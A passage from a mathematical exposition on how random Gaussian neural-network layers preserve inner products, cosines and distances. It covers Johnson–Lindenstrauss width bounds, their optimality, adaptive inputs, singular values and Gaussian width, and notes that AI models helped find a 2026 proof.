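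$$\text{s.d.}(\theta_{\text{out}})\approx\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt N},\qquad \text{s.d.}(\rho_{\text{out}})\approx\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\sqrt N}=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt N}.$$

The second formula is classical in statistics. The output cosine is the sample correlation of $N$ Gaussian pairs, computed without subtracting the means because they are known to be zero. The table gives standard deviations for unit inputs and 1000 neurons.

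| Input cosine $\rho$ | Inner product | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.8° |
| 0.6 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 1.4° |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.0060 | 0.79° |
| 0.99 | 0.044 | 0.0006 | 0.26° |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0 | 0° |

The inner product would need 50 times as many neurons to match the cosine's accuracy at $\rho=0.9$, and 5000 times as many at $\rho=0.99$. When two inputs point in nearly the same direction, weights that make one output too long also make the other too long, and they inflate the inner product by nearly the same factor as the product of the two lengths. Dividing the inner product by that product removes most of this shared error. Perpendicular inputs have no such shared error, so the division doesn't improve accuracy at $\rho=0$.

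It is hard to do much better than the cosine. If the input lengths are known, one can estimate $\rho$ from the outputs by maximum likelihood, which means solving a cubic equation that Li, Hastie and Church studied in 2006. Li gives the variance of this estimate as $(1-\rho^2)^2/(N(1+\rho^2))$. This is the theoretical limit for wide layers, and it is never less than half the variance of the cosine. Li and Li (2023), in *OPORP*, use the same kind of normalization as the cosine in a method for compressing embeddings, the vectors that trained models use to represent words or images.

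For training, the raw inner product might seem to be the quantity that counts, since it determines how far an update made for $x$ moves the response to $y$. But the same update also moves the response to $x$, by an amount proportional to $\|Wx\|^2$. For inputs of equal length the ratio of the two movements is

$$\frac{\langle Wx,Wy\rangle}{\|Wx\|^2}=\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\frac mA ,$$

with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\sqrt N$, or 0.014 at $\rho=0.9$. Much of the length error cancels here too.

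The expectation of the output cosine $\rho_{\text{out}}$ is closer to zero than the input cosine $\rho$ by about $\rho(1-\rho^2)/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. For $\rho=0.6$ and 1000 neurons, the difference is 0.0002, a hundredth of the standard deviation of $\rho_{\text{out}}$. Nachum and colleagues use a "mean similarity", the expected inner product divided by the square root of the product of the expected squared lengths, which equals $\rho$ exactly for a linear layer.

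### Confidence intervals

The formula $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt N$ is awkward for anyone who sees only the outputs, because it contains the unknown $\rho$. The distribution is also skewed when $\rho$ is near 1, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. Statisticians deal with both problems by Fisher's transform,

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Its derivative is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which cancels the factor in the standard deviation. The transformed output cosine is therefore roughly normal around the transformed input cosine, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N-2}$ whatever the angle. (The usual textbook formula has $N-3$, because subtracting the means uses up one more degree of freedom.)

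Suppose a layer of 10 neurons produces two outputs with a cosine of 0.9. Fisher's transform gives $z=1.47\pm0.69$, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.97 for the input cosine. Using the standard error $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt N$ directly would give 0.78 to 1.02, which includes impossible values above 1. With 1000 neurons and an output cosine of 0.6, the endpoints from the two methods agree to within 0.002.

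Tadić and colleagues note that the plain normal approximation has a poor reputation for correlation coefficients, but they find in simulations that it works for moderately wide projections. They say 6400 dimensions are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% probability. This is very cautious, because an error of 0.05 at that width is at least four standard deviations. By their own formula, about 1540 dimensions would be enough.

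### Perpendicular inputs and near ties

All these guarantees are additive. A relative guarantee, such as "within 10% of the true inner product", would require the outputs of perpendicular inputs to have an inner product of exactly zero. This almost never happens, and the output inner product is equally likely to be positive or negative. Tadić and colleagues give the example of $x=(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $y=(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ with 2000 coordinates. Their inner product is 0, but after projection to 100 dimensions it has a standard deviation of 100, which is 10% of $\|x\|\|y\|=1000$, as the variance formula predicts.

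Inputs that are almost perpendicular have a similar problem. The ratio of the standard deviation to the true inner product is $\sqrt{(1+1/\rho^2)/N}$, which at $\rho=0.01$ and 1000 neurons is about 3.2, so even the sign is unreliable. By the cotangent formula, the sign flips exactly when $m/A$ falls below $-\cot\theta_{\text{in}}$ (for positive $\rho$), and $\sqrt N\,m/A$ has Student's t-distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom. This gives the exact probability of a flip, which Tadić and colleagues also derive:

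$$\Pr[\text{sign flips}]=\Pr\!\Big[T_N>\frac{|\rho|\sqrt N}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big].$$

With 1000 neurons, the probability that the inner product changes sign is 38% at cosine similarity $\rho=0.01$, 17% at $\rho=0.03$ and 0.08% at $\rho=0.1$. Kabán's earlier bound, $\exp(-N\rho^2/8)$, gives an upper limit of 29% at $\rho=0.1$.

The same formula gives the probability that a layer reverses the order of two neighbours. Let $w$ be a query and let $u$ and $v$ be two candidates, with $u$ more similar to $w$. Their order by inner product flips when $\langle Ww,W(u-v)\rangle$ is negative, so we replace $\rho$ with the cosine between $w$ and $u-v$. Suppose all three are unit vectors, and $u$ and $v$ have cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 with $w$. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 0.5, a layer of 1000 neurons reverses their order with probability 26%. If it is 0.98, the probability is only 0.08%, because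 the two inner products have nearly the same error. Ranking by output cosines lowers the 26% to about 20%, so near ties between dissimilar candidates are still easily reversed.

Unequal lengths make comparisons between inner products less reliable. Tadić and colleagues study graphs in which each node's vector has a 1 for every neighbour and 0 elsewhere. If a node with ten neighbours and a node with ten million share a single neighbour, their inner product is 1, but the product of their lengths is 10,000, so projecting to 256 dimensions adds noise with a standard deviation of 625. The small node's inner product with itself is only 10, so in nearly half of all random projections it appears more similar to the huge node than to itself.

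They tested the effect on a Wikipedia graph with about three million pages, again with 256 dimensions. The scores below compare the top ten after projection with the true top ten under the same similarity measure, and a score of 1 means the projection lost nothing. Each score is an average over 300 sampled pages.

| Similarity measure | Pages with few links | Pages with many links |
|---|---|---|
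| Inner product of 0/1 vectors | 0.327 | 0.899 |
| Inner product after dividing each vector by its number of links | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Cosine | 0.999 | 0.895 |

Dividing each page's vector by its number of links does not solve the problem, because pages with few links then have the longer vectors and outrank the true neighbours of the hubs. Cosine similarity works well for both hubs and pages with few links.

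### A shared bias

Now give the layer a random bias vector $b$, independent of the weights, whose entries have mean zero and variance $s^2/N$. It cancels in distances, but it adds $s^2$ to the expected inner product and to both expected squared lengths, so in a wide layer

$$\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\frac{\langle x,y\rangle+s^2}{\sqrt{(\|x\|^2+s^2)(\|y\|^2+s^2)}} .$$

For unit inputs, the output cosine is $(\rho+s^2)/(1+s^2)$. With $s=1$, a cosine of 0.6 rises to 0.8, and two opposite inputs have perpendicular outputs. The outputs are longer than the inputs but no further apart, so the angle between them is smaller. For the longer inputs $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, the cosine rises only from 0.6 to 0.615.

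If the inputs have different lengths, a bias can also lower the cosine. For example, a unit vector and ten times that vector have a cosine of 1. Without a bias, their outputs would still have a cosine of 1, but with $s=1$ their cosine is about 0.77.

A Gaussian bias acts like an extra input coordinate, here equal to $s$. The formulas for the standard deviation and Fisher's transform therefore still apply if we replace $\rho$ with the cosine of the extended inputs. Adding neurons brings the output cosine closer to this shifted value rather than to $\rho$.

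## How many neurons are needed

The tail bound for a single length gives a neuron count for a chosen error tolerance and probability of exceeding it. For example, keeping every squared distance among 10,000 inputs within 10% of its original value, with 99% probability, takes nearly 10,000 neurons by this bound.

### One pair of inputs

For the squared distance between two fixed inputs, the tail bound $2\exp(-\frac N2(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}))$ is at most $\delta$ when

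$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

Burr, Gao and Knoll (2018), in *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations*, credit this count to Achlioptas. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the numerator is 10.6 and the denominator is 0.00467, so about 2,270 neurons are enough.

Fewer neurons are enough. The ratio of squared distances is roughly normal with variance $2/N$, and a normal variable stays within 2.576 standard deviations of its mean 99% of the time. Keeping the ratio within 10% of its mean that often therefore takes $N=2\,(2.576/0.1)^2\approx1{,}330$ neurons. The exact chi-squared distribution gives nearly the same number, to within a few neurons.

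Keeping the plain distance to within 10%, rather than its square, takes only about 670 neurons by the same bound.

For cosines in a wide layer, the condition $N>c\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ of Nachum and colleagues works with $c=2$. This is because the output cosine has a standard deviation of at most about $1/\sqrt N$, and a normal variable differs from its mean by more than $z$ standard deviations with probability at most $e^{-z^2/2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the condition requires about 920 neurons. A direct calculation gives about 660 for perpendicular inputs and 280 for inputs with a cosine of 0.6. The proof that controls four separate lengths would require about 12,200.

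### Every pair in a dataset

By the union bound, the probability that the layer distorts any of the $n(n-1)/2$ distances among $n$ inputs too much is at most $n^2\exp(-\frac N2(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}))$, which is at most $\delta$ when

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{4\ln n+2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The table gives this count for $\delta=0.01$, with the one-pair count in the top row.

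| Inputs | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2,270 | 610 | 290 | 130 |
| 100 | 5,920 | 1,590 | 770 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 9,870 | 2,660 | 1,280 | 550 |
| 1 million | 13,820 | 3,720 | 1,790 | 770 |
| 1 billion | 19,740 | 5,310 | 2,560 | 1,110 |

The required width depends far more on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ than on the size of the dataset. Going from 10,000 inputs to 20,000 adds about 600 neurons at $\varepsilon=0.1$, whereas halving $\varepsilon$ nearly quadruples the width. Bandeira and colleagues point out that this weak dependence on dataset size suits data that arrive one point at a time, since one needs only a rough estimate of $\log n$ before sampling the random map. Adding the origin to the set preserves the lengths of the inputs as well, and raises the required width by less than one neuron.

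The exponential bound makes these numbers larger than necessary. With exact chi-squared probabilities, the count for 10,000 inputs at $\varepsilon=0.1$ drops from 9,870 to about 8,350. The union bound can also inflate the count, depending on the data. If all 10,000 inputs lie on one line, their differences are parallel, so a linear layer stretches every distance by the same factor and 1,330 neurons are enough for all of them. If the inputs are perpendicular and equally long, the union bound is almost tight.

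For perpendicular inputs, we can also check directly that a much narrower layer fails. We split the 10,000 inputs into 5,000 pairs. The differences within pairs are perpendicular to one another, so their errors are independent. With 2,000 neurons, each squared distance has about a 0.16% chance of being off by more than 10%, so the chance that all 5,000 are within 10% is below 0.1%.

Textbooks often give a smaller count, due to Dasgupta and Gupta:

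$$N\;\ge\;\frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The bound gives about 7,900 neurons for 10,000 inputs at $\varepsilon=0.1$. But it has no $\delta$ term, and the proof guarantees success only with probability at least $1/n$, here 0.01%. Each pair fails with probability at most $2/n^2$, so multiplying by the number of pairs bounds the probability of any failure by $1-1/n$. This is enough to prove that a good map exists. It is also enough for someone who can check the result and redraw, since, as Bandeira and colleagues note, a number of attempts proportional to $n$ raises the chance of success to any desired constant. People who initialize a neural network normally draw the weights once and start training. A single draw is still likely to work here, because the exact chi-squared probabilities show that a Gaussian layer of 7,900 neurons succeeds at least 96% of the time.

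### Beside the widths of real layers

The next table reverses the calculation and gives the error for each width. The typical error is the standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$ of the squared distance for one pair. The other two columns use the exponential bound to give an error limit that holds with 99% probability.

| Layer | Width $N$ | Typical error | Guaranteed, one pair | Guaranteed, all pairs of 10,000 inputs |
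|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of LeNet-300-100, a 1990s digit recognizer | 300 | 8.2% | 30% | 83% |
| Small transformer, narrow layer | 768 | 5.1% | 18% | 41% |
| Small transformer, wide layer | 3,072 | 2.6% | 8.6% | 18% |
| Fully connected layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image recognizer | 4,096 | 2.2% | 7.4% | 16% |
| Wide layer of GPT-3, a 2020 language model | 49,152 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

These figures cover only the weighted sums, before the activation function. For the digit recognizer, the guarantee over all pairs is nearly useless, since it allows squared distances to shrink to a sixth of their size. But the typical error is only 8% in squared distance, or 4% in distance. Training responds to all pairs together, so one badly distorted pair among fifty million probably matters little, and the typical error is the better guide to how such a layer behaves.

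At these widths a layer may well increase the dimension of its input, although people usually describe the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as a tool for reducing dimension. LeNet's digit images have 784 pixels, so a layer of 9,870 neurons would have more than twelve times as many outputs as inputs. The same layer would reduce the dimension of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates.

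### No blind linear map does much better

If the random matrix is drawn without seeing the data, changing its distribution can reduce the number of neurons needed for one pair by at most a constant factor. Kane, Meka and Nelson (2011), in *Almost Optimal Explicit Johnson-Lindenstrauss Families*, gave an elementary proof that every such distribution over linear maps needs at least some constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Jayram and Woodruff had already proved a similar bound using communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. Noga Alon's 2003 bound was weaker by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

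Burr and colleagues sharpened the elementary argument to show that the constant is 4. Suppose a matrix drawn from a distribution over $N \times d$ matrices preserves the squared length of every fixed unit vector to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same probability bound holds for a random unit vector $w$ drawn independently of the matrix, so at least one matrix $A$ in the distribution fails on at most a fraction $\delta$ of all unit vectors.

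Now consider what $A$ does to a random $w$. Multiplying by $A$ discards the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to all the rows. The part that remains has a squared length $s$, which fluctuates around $N/d$. The squared length of the output is $s$ times a factor $c$ that depends only on the direction of the remaining part, and this direction is independent of $s$. So no choice of matrix can make $c$ compensate for the fluctuations in $s$. If $c$ is at least $d/N$, the output is too long whenever $s$ exceeds $N/d$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$. If $c$ is smaller, the output is too short whenever $s$ falls below $N/d$ by the same fraction. When $d$ is much larger than $N$, each of these events has a probability of roughly $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/4}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

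$$N\approx\frac{4\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The upper bound for a Gaussian layer approaches the same expression as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ go to zero, so in that limit no blind linear map does better. But the formula is not a lower bound at everyday values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, it gives about 1,840 neurons, while a Gaussian layer needs only 1,330.

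The argument extends to $n$ unit vectors drawn independently at random. A fixed matrix keeps all their lengths with reasonable probability only if it fails on at most about one unit vector in $n$, which takes roughly $4\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. For small $\varepsilon$ and large $n$, the union bound guarantees that about $8\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep all pairwise distances. A better blind distribution could therefore reduce the number of neurons by at most half.

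All of this assumes that the input dimension $d$ is large. Once $N$ reaches $d$, a layer can preserve every distance exactly by copying its input and setting any remaining outputs to zero, but this does not reduce the distortion from independent Gaussian weights.

### Maps fitted to the data

A map built for one particular dataset has more freedom, so it might need fewer dimensions. Johnson and Lindenstrauss already knew that the dimension must grow like $\log n$ at a fixed accuracy. In 2003, Alon showed that some sets of $n$ points need on the order of $\log(n)/(\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ dimensions. In 2014, Larsen and Nelson removed the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ factor from this lower bound for linear maps, but it remained open whether a nonlinear map could do better.

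*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* proved that some sets of $n$ points need on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions under any map, linear or not. The result covers nearly all useful values of $\varepsilon$, those above about $1/\sqrt n$ when the points have at least $n$ coordinates. Earlier proofs used nearly perpendicular points, which are poor test cases for very small $\varepsilon$ because constructions from error-correcting codes fit them into fewer dimensions. The new proof is based on how much information the images of the points must contain.

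Take $\varepsilon=1/160$ and inputs with a million coordinates. Choose any set $S$ of 100 coordinates, and let $y_S$ be the unit vector with 0.1 in each coordinate in $S$ and 0 elsewhere. Its inner product with the $j$-th standard basis vector is 0.1 if $j$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a map keeps the squared distances among the origin, the basis vectors and $y_S$ to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. It then changes each of these inner products by at most $4\varepsilon=0.025$. The images therefore determine $S$, since the inner products are at least 0.075 for members of $S$ and at most 0.025 for all others.

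Specifying 100 coordinates out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, so the image of $y_S$ has to hold that much information. If each dimension of the image holds only a constant number of bits, then $N$ must be at least of order 1,470. That condition is hard to establish because recording every image vector to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per dimension, which gives roughly Alon's bound again. The paper avoids this extra factor by storing approximate inner products between the image of $y_S$ and the images of the basis vectors. The million inner products form a vector in an $N$-dimensional subspace, and a constant number of bits per dimension is enough to specify them approximately.

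The constants are poor. In this example, the argument rules out a few hundred dimensions at most, while the union bound requires more dimensions than the million coordinates the points started with. The theorem does establish how the required dimension grows with $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

That left the smallest values of $\varepsilon$. Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, proved a lower bound of order $\log(2+\varepsilon^2n)/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$ down to $2/\sqrt n$. They showed that if the points could always be mapped into far fewer dimensions, their inner products could be stored in fewer bits than the minimum required. They also proved a partial upper bound. Given two lists of $n$ vectors of length at most 1, they could find new vectors in a dimension of that order that preserve every inner product between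 the lists to within $\varepsilon$, though inner products within a list could change arbitrarily.

In August 2026, Jain proved the full upper bound that Larsen and Nelson had conjectured. Up to a constant factor, the number of dimensions that $n$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$ may need is

$$\min\Big\{d,\;n-1,\;\frac{\log(2+\varepsilon^2n)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\},$$

and a linear map achieves it. For a million points, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 9.2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and to 4.6 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The saving is therefore modest unless one wants very accurate distances.

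The proof repeatedly halves the dimension. In each halving, a Gaussian matrix with $r$ rows has an error of order $\sqrt{\log(n)/r}$, because the union bound requires every pair to stay within the error bound. Jain's construction reduces this to $\sqrt{\log(2+n/r)/r}$ by allowing some pairs to reach an error limit. It starts from a matrix that preserves all distances and changes it in small random steps. When a pair's error reaches the limit, later steps leave its distance unchanged. Each such pair removes one direction in which the matrix can change. A symmetric $k \times k$ matrix has about $k^2/2$ free entries, so the random steps can continue after a number of pairs proportional to $k^2$ have reached the limit. The errors from successive halvings form a geometric series, so their sum stays of order $\varepsilon$.

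AI models found the central construction. Jain first asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro for a repeatable step that halves the dimension. The attempt failed, but the exchange led Jain to restate the problem as lowering the rank of a matrix. Jain then gave GPT 5.6 Sol that formulation and some references, and it produced the random walk that the proof is built on. After the paper appeared, Or Zamir told Jain that the same model had produced an essentially identical proof in an earlier conversation. Zamir had given it little more than the goal of halving the dimension. The model came up with the rank formulation itself and first found a different proof, then produced the random walk when Zamir asked for something more combinatorial.

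None of this lowers the number of neurons a layer needs at initialization. The random walk has to track the error of every pair, so the construction requires the data. Because the resulting map is linear, its matrix could be used as a layer's starting weights, but that would no longer be random initialization. For weights drawn without using the data, the lower bound of about $4\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ still holds when the input dimension is large.

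### Keeping nearest neighbours

Knowing which inputs are close together may not require accurate distances. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* gives a width bound for preserving the $k$-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins two points if either is among the $k$ points nearest to the other. Researchers use such graphs to approximate the shape of a dataset they know only through samples.

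Distances can change without altering the graph as long as no neighbour drops out of the first $k$. Let $a$ be the squared distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $b$ the squared distance to the next one. If the layer changes all squared distances by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, then $a$ grows to at most $(1+\varepsilon)a$ and $b$ shrinks to no less than $(1-\varepsilon)b$. The order survives if

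$$a\;\le\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,b .$$

When this margin exists at every point of the dataset, a Gaussian layer with weight variance $1/N$ preserves the whole graph with probability at least $1-n(n-1)\exp(-\frac N4(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3))$. For 10,000 points, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this takes about 10,230 neurons, slightly more than 9,870 because the paper uses a looser tail bound. Adding a bias does not change this result.

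The required margin is hard to meet. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each of the 10,000 points must have its $(k+1)$-th neighbour at least 10.6% farther away than its $k$-th. Suppose the points are scattered evenly in ten dimensions and $k=10$. The typical gap between the tenth and eleventh neighbours is then about 0.7%, which would require about two million neurons. The smallest gap among the 10,000 points is around one part in a million, for which the formula gives about $10^{14}$ neurons. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for data that fall into well-separated clusters of about $k+1$ points. For other data, it is more realistic to expect a wide layer to keep most of the graph but swap some neighbours that were almost equally far away.

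The same paper has a related result for a two-layer ReLU network in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. Under some technical assumptions, if that layer is wide enough, the neighbour graph of its weighted sums still matches the graph of the inputs after any number of training steps. In very wide layers, each weight changes so little during training that the weight matrix stays close to its random initial values.

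## A fixed set of inputs versus every possible input

All the width bounds so far assume that the inputs do not depend on the weights. A photograph taken a year after initialization satisfies this assumption, as long as the weights did not influence which photograph was chosen. If they did, the bounds no longer apply, and the layer may even map the input to zero.

### Inputs that depend on the weights

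A single neuron with weights $(0.6,-0.8)$ turns the input $(4,3)$, which has length 5, into $2.4-2.4=0$. Every layer with fewer neurons $N$ than input dimensions $d$ also sends some nonzero inputs to zero. The inputs a layer sends to zero form its null space, which has at least $d-N$ dimensions. The first layer of the digit recognizer LeNet-300-100 maps 784 pixels to 300 neurons, so its null space has at least 484 dimensions. Anyone who knows the weights can find vectors in this null space by solving linear equations, and adding one of them to an image leaves all 300 weighted sums unchanged.

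An input that comes out too long is just as easy to find. If the input is a copy of one neuron's weights, that neuron responds strongly, and the squared length grows by a factor of about $1+d/N$. For the digit recognizer this factor is 3.6, while the squared length of an independent input is typically off by 8%.

*Dimensionality Reduction for k-Distance Applied to Persistent Homology* (2021) points out that a linear map that nearly preserves the length of every point on the unit sphere needs at least as many output dimensions as input dimensions. Any matrix with fewer output dimensions has a null space, so it maps some nonzero inputs to zero. The same paper cites a result of Narayanan and Nelson that a nonlinear map fitted to $n$ chosen points can nearly preserve the distance from each of them to every point in the space, with only one dimension more than the lemma's bound.

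An attacker who can submit inputs to a layer and see only the length of each output can still find a nonzero input that the layer sends to zero. By a variant of the polarization identity, the output lengths for two basis vectors and their sum determine the inner product of two columns of $W$. Each column has only $N$ coordinates, so any $N+1$ columns are linearly dependent. The attacker can compute the coefficients of a dependence from the inner products, and these coefficients form the input. For 300 neurons this takes $301\cdot302/2=45{,}451$ measurements. *The Cost of Compression* (2025) describes earlier attacks that need only on the order of $N$ measurements to find an input whose output length is badly wrong.

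Hiding the exact lengths helps only to a point. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no method of estimating lengths from the output of a linear map into fewer dimensions can stay accurate over a polynomial number of inputs when each input may depend on earlier answers. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, showed that at constant accuracy an attacker needs only about $N^2$ inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, for any matrix with more than $40N$ input dimensions. The attacker submits a signal plus Gaussian noise and uses the answers to reshape the noise until the layer's outputs no longer distinguish long signals from short ones. Nearly half the answers in some batch are then wrong, even if whoever answers knows the matrix and the attack and changes the answering rule after every query. Known defences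 withstand about $N^2$ queries, so the bound is nearly tight. If the attacker had to fix all the inputs in advance, the same layer could preserve the lengths of exponentially many in $N$.

### The best and worst directions

When the layer has at least as many neurons as inputs, it almost surely has no null space, but it still stretches some directions more than others. The stretch factors along its principal directions are the singular values of $W$. The smallest and largest, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, are the best constants in

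$$s_{\min}\|x\|\le\|Wx\|\le s_{\max}\|x\|\qquad\text{for all }x .$$

Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, survey what is known about them. For our Gaussian layer with weight variance $1/N$, all singular values lie between

$$1-\sqrt{d/N}-t/\sqrt N\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\sqrt{d/N}+t/\sqrt N$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2/2}$. With 1000 inputs and 4000 neurons, they lie between 0.45 and 1.55 with 99% probability. The table leaves out the fluctuation term, which vanishes in large layers.

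| Neurons | Smallest stretch | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| $N=300$, $d=784$ | 0 | 2.62 |
| $N=d$ | near 0 | 2 |
| $N=2d$ | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| $N=4d$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $N=100d$ | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A square layer is a borderline case. It is almost surely invertible, so in principle it loses no information, but its smallest singular value is of order $1/N$. Von Neumann and Goldstine predicted this scaling, and Edelman and Szarek later proved it for Gaussian matrices. Edelman's limiting distribution gives a median of about $0.55/N$. A layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 neurons therefore typically shrinks vectors in some direction by a factor of about 1,800 and nearly doubles the length of vectors in another.

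Keeping every possible squared length within 10% of its original value would take about 420 neurons per input dimension. A digit image has 784 pixels, so that is about 330,000 neurons, compared with 9,870 for all pairs among 10,000 fixed images.

### Why a fixed input misses the bad directions

These extremes are consistent with the lemma because a fixed input almost never points along them. Let $s_i$ be the singular values and $c_i$ the components of a unit input $x$ along the corresponding principal directions, with zeros among the $s_i$ if the layer has a null space. Then

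$$\|Wx\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^d s_i^2c_i^2,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^d c_i^2=1 .$$

The squared output length is thus a weighted average of the squared singular values, with weights $c_i^2$. Rotating a Gaussian matrix does not change its distribution, so its principal directions are uniformly random relative to any fixed input. Each weight therefore averages about $1/d$, whether the matrix stretches or shrinks the corresponding direction.

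This also explains the size of the error. In a large layer, the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance $d/N$. Averaging them over $d$ random components divides the variance by about $d/2$. The result is $2/N$, the same variance found earlier from the chi-squared distribution.

For the earlier square layer of 1000 neurons, the lower tail bound from the Gaussian proof shows that the probability that the layer at least halves the squared length of a fixed input is at most about $10^{-42}$. Yet the same layer shrinks the squared length of inputs in some directions by far more than a factor of two.

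On average, 62% of a fixed image's squared length lies in the digit recognizer's null space, and the layer discards it. The layer multiplies the squared length of the remaining 38% by about 2.6, which restores the total. But if someone uses the weights to remove the null-space part from the image, the edited image and the original produce exactly the same output, even though their cosine similarity is about 0.62.

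### Subspaces

Between a finite list of inputs and every possible input lie infinite sets with some structure. The simplest is a $k$-dimensional subspace, such as all weighted sums of $k$ fixed images. By rotating the coordinates, we can make the subspace consist of the vectors that use only the first $k$ coordinates. On those vectors, the layer acts as an $N\times k$ Gaussian matrix, so its stretch factors run from about $1-\sqrt{k/N}$ to $1+\sqrt{k/N}$. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give the guarantee

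$$\max_{x\in V,\;x\ne0}\left|\frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|}-1\right|\le\sqrt{\frac kN}+\beta\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-2e^{-\beta^2N/2}.$$

Keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $N$ of order $k/\varepsilon^2$. Here and below, $\varepsilon$ is the error in length, not squared length. The difference between two vectors in a subspace is also in the subspace, so the same bound covers all distances between vectors in it.

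For colour photographs with 150,528 coordinates, it takes about 6,000 neurons to preserve every length in a fixed 20-dimensional subspace to within 10%, with 99% probability. The same bound gives about 15 million neurons for the whole input space.

The factor $k$ also follows from the union bound. A subspace contains infinitely many directions, but some set of at most $5^k$ points comes within $1/2$ of every point on its unit sphere. Because the layer is linear, bounding its distortion on those points also bounds it on the rest of the sphere. The logarithm of $5^k$ is about $1.6k$, which replaces the $\log n$ of the finite case. Any $n$ inputs lie in a subspace of dimension at most $n$, so one could apply this guarantee to a whole dataset, but the width would have to grow like $n$ instead of $\log n$ because the guarantee would also cover every weighted sum of the inputs.

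### Gaussian width

A single quantity handles finite sets, subspaces and many curved sets. Let $S$ be a set of unit vectors, and let $g$ be a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The Gaussian width of $S$ is

$$w(S)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x\in S}\langle g,x\rangle ,$$

the average of how far the set reaches in a random direction. To preserve the distances within a dataset, we take $S$ to be the directions of all differences between its points. Bandeira and colleagues prove a theorem of Yehoram Gordon by which the expected largest and smallest stretch factors on $S$ lie between about $1-w(S)/\sqrt N$ and $1+w(S)/\sqrt N$. With probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2/2}$, all stretch factors on $S$ are within about $(w(S)+t)/\sqrt N$ of 1. The layer thus needs on the order of $w(S)^2/\varepsilon^2$ neurons.

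The proof replaces the matrix with two random vectors. The matrix $G=\sqrt N\,W$ has standard normal entries, and the length of $Gx$ is the maximum of $\langle u,Gx\rangle$ over unit vectors $u$. Gordon compared these variables with the simpler $\langle h,u\rangle+\langle g,x\rangle$, where $h$ is an independent Gaussian vector with $N$ coordinates. Maximizing the first term over $u$ gives $\|h\|$, which is close to $\sqrt N$. On average, the second term adds $w(S)$ at its maximum over $S$ and subtracts $w(S)$ at its minimum. The simpler variables differ from one another at least as much as the original ones do, so comparison inequalities for Gaussian variables give bounds on the extremes of $\|Gx\|$.

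| Set of directions $S$ | $w(S)^2$ |
|---|---|
| $m$ fixed directions | at most $2\ln m$ |
| All directions in a $k$-dimensional subspace | about $k$ |
| All directions with at most $s$ nonzero coordinates | of order $s\ln(d/s)$ |
| All directions in the input space | about $d$ |

The first row matches the lemma's logarithm up to a constant. The third row is relevant to natural images because they are approximately sparse in a wavelet basis, meaning a few wavelet patterns account for most of each image. The layer does not have to be designed for that basis, since a rotation leaves the distribution of its weights unchanged.

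A related result of Gordon's, called escape through a mesh, shows that if $w(S)$ is well below $\sqrt N$, the null space probably contains no direction in $S$. A narrow layer can therefore map any two distinct points in a large structured set to different outputs, even though its null space has most of the input space's dimensions.

### Curved data

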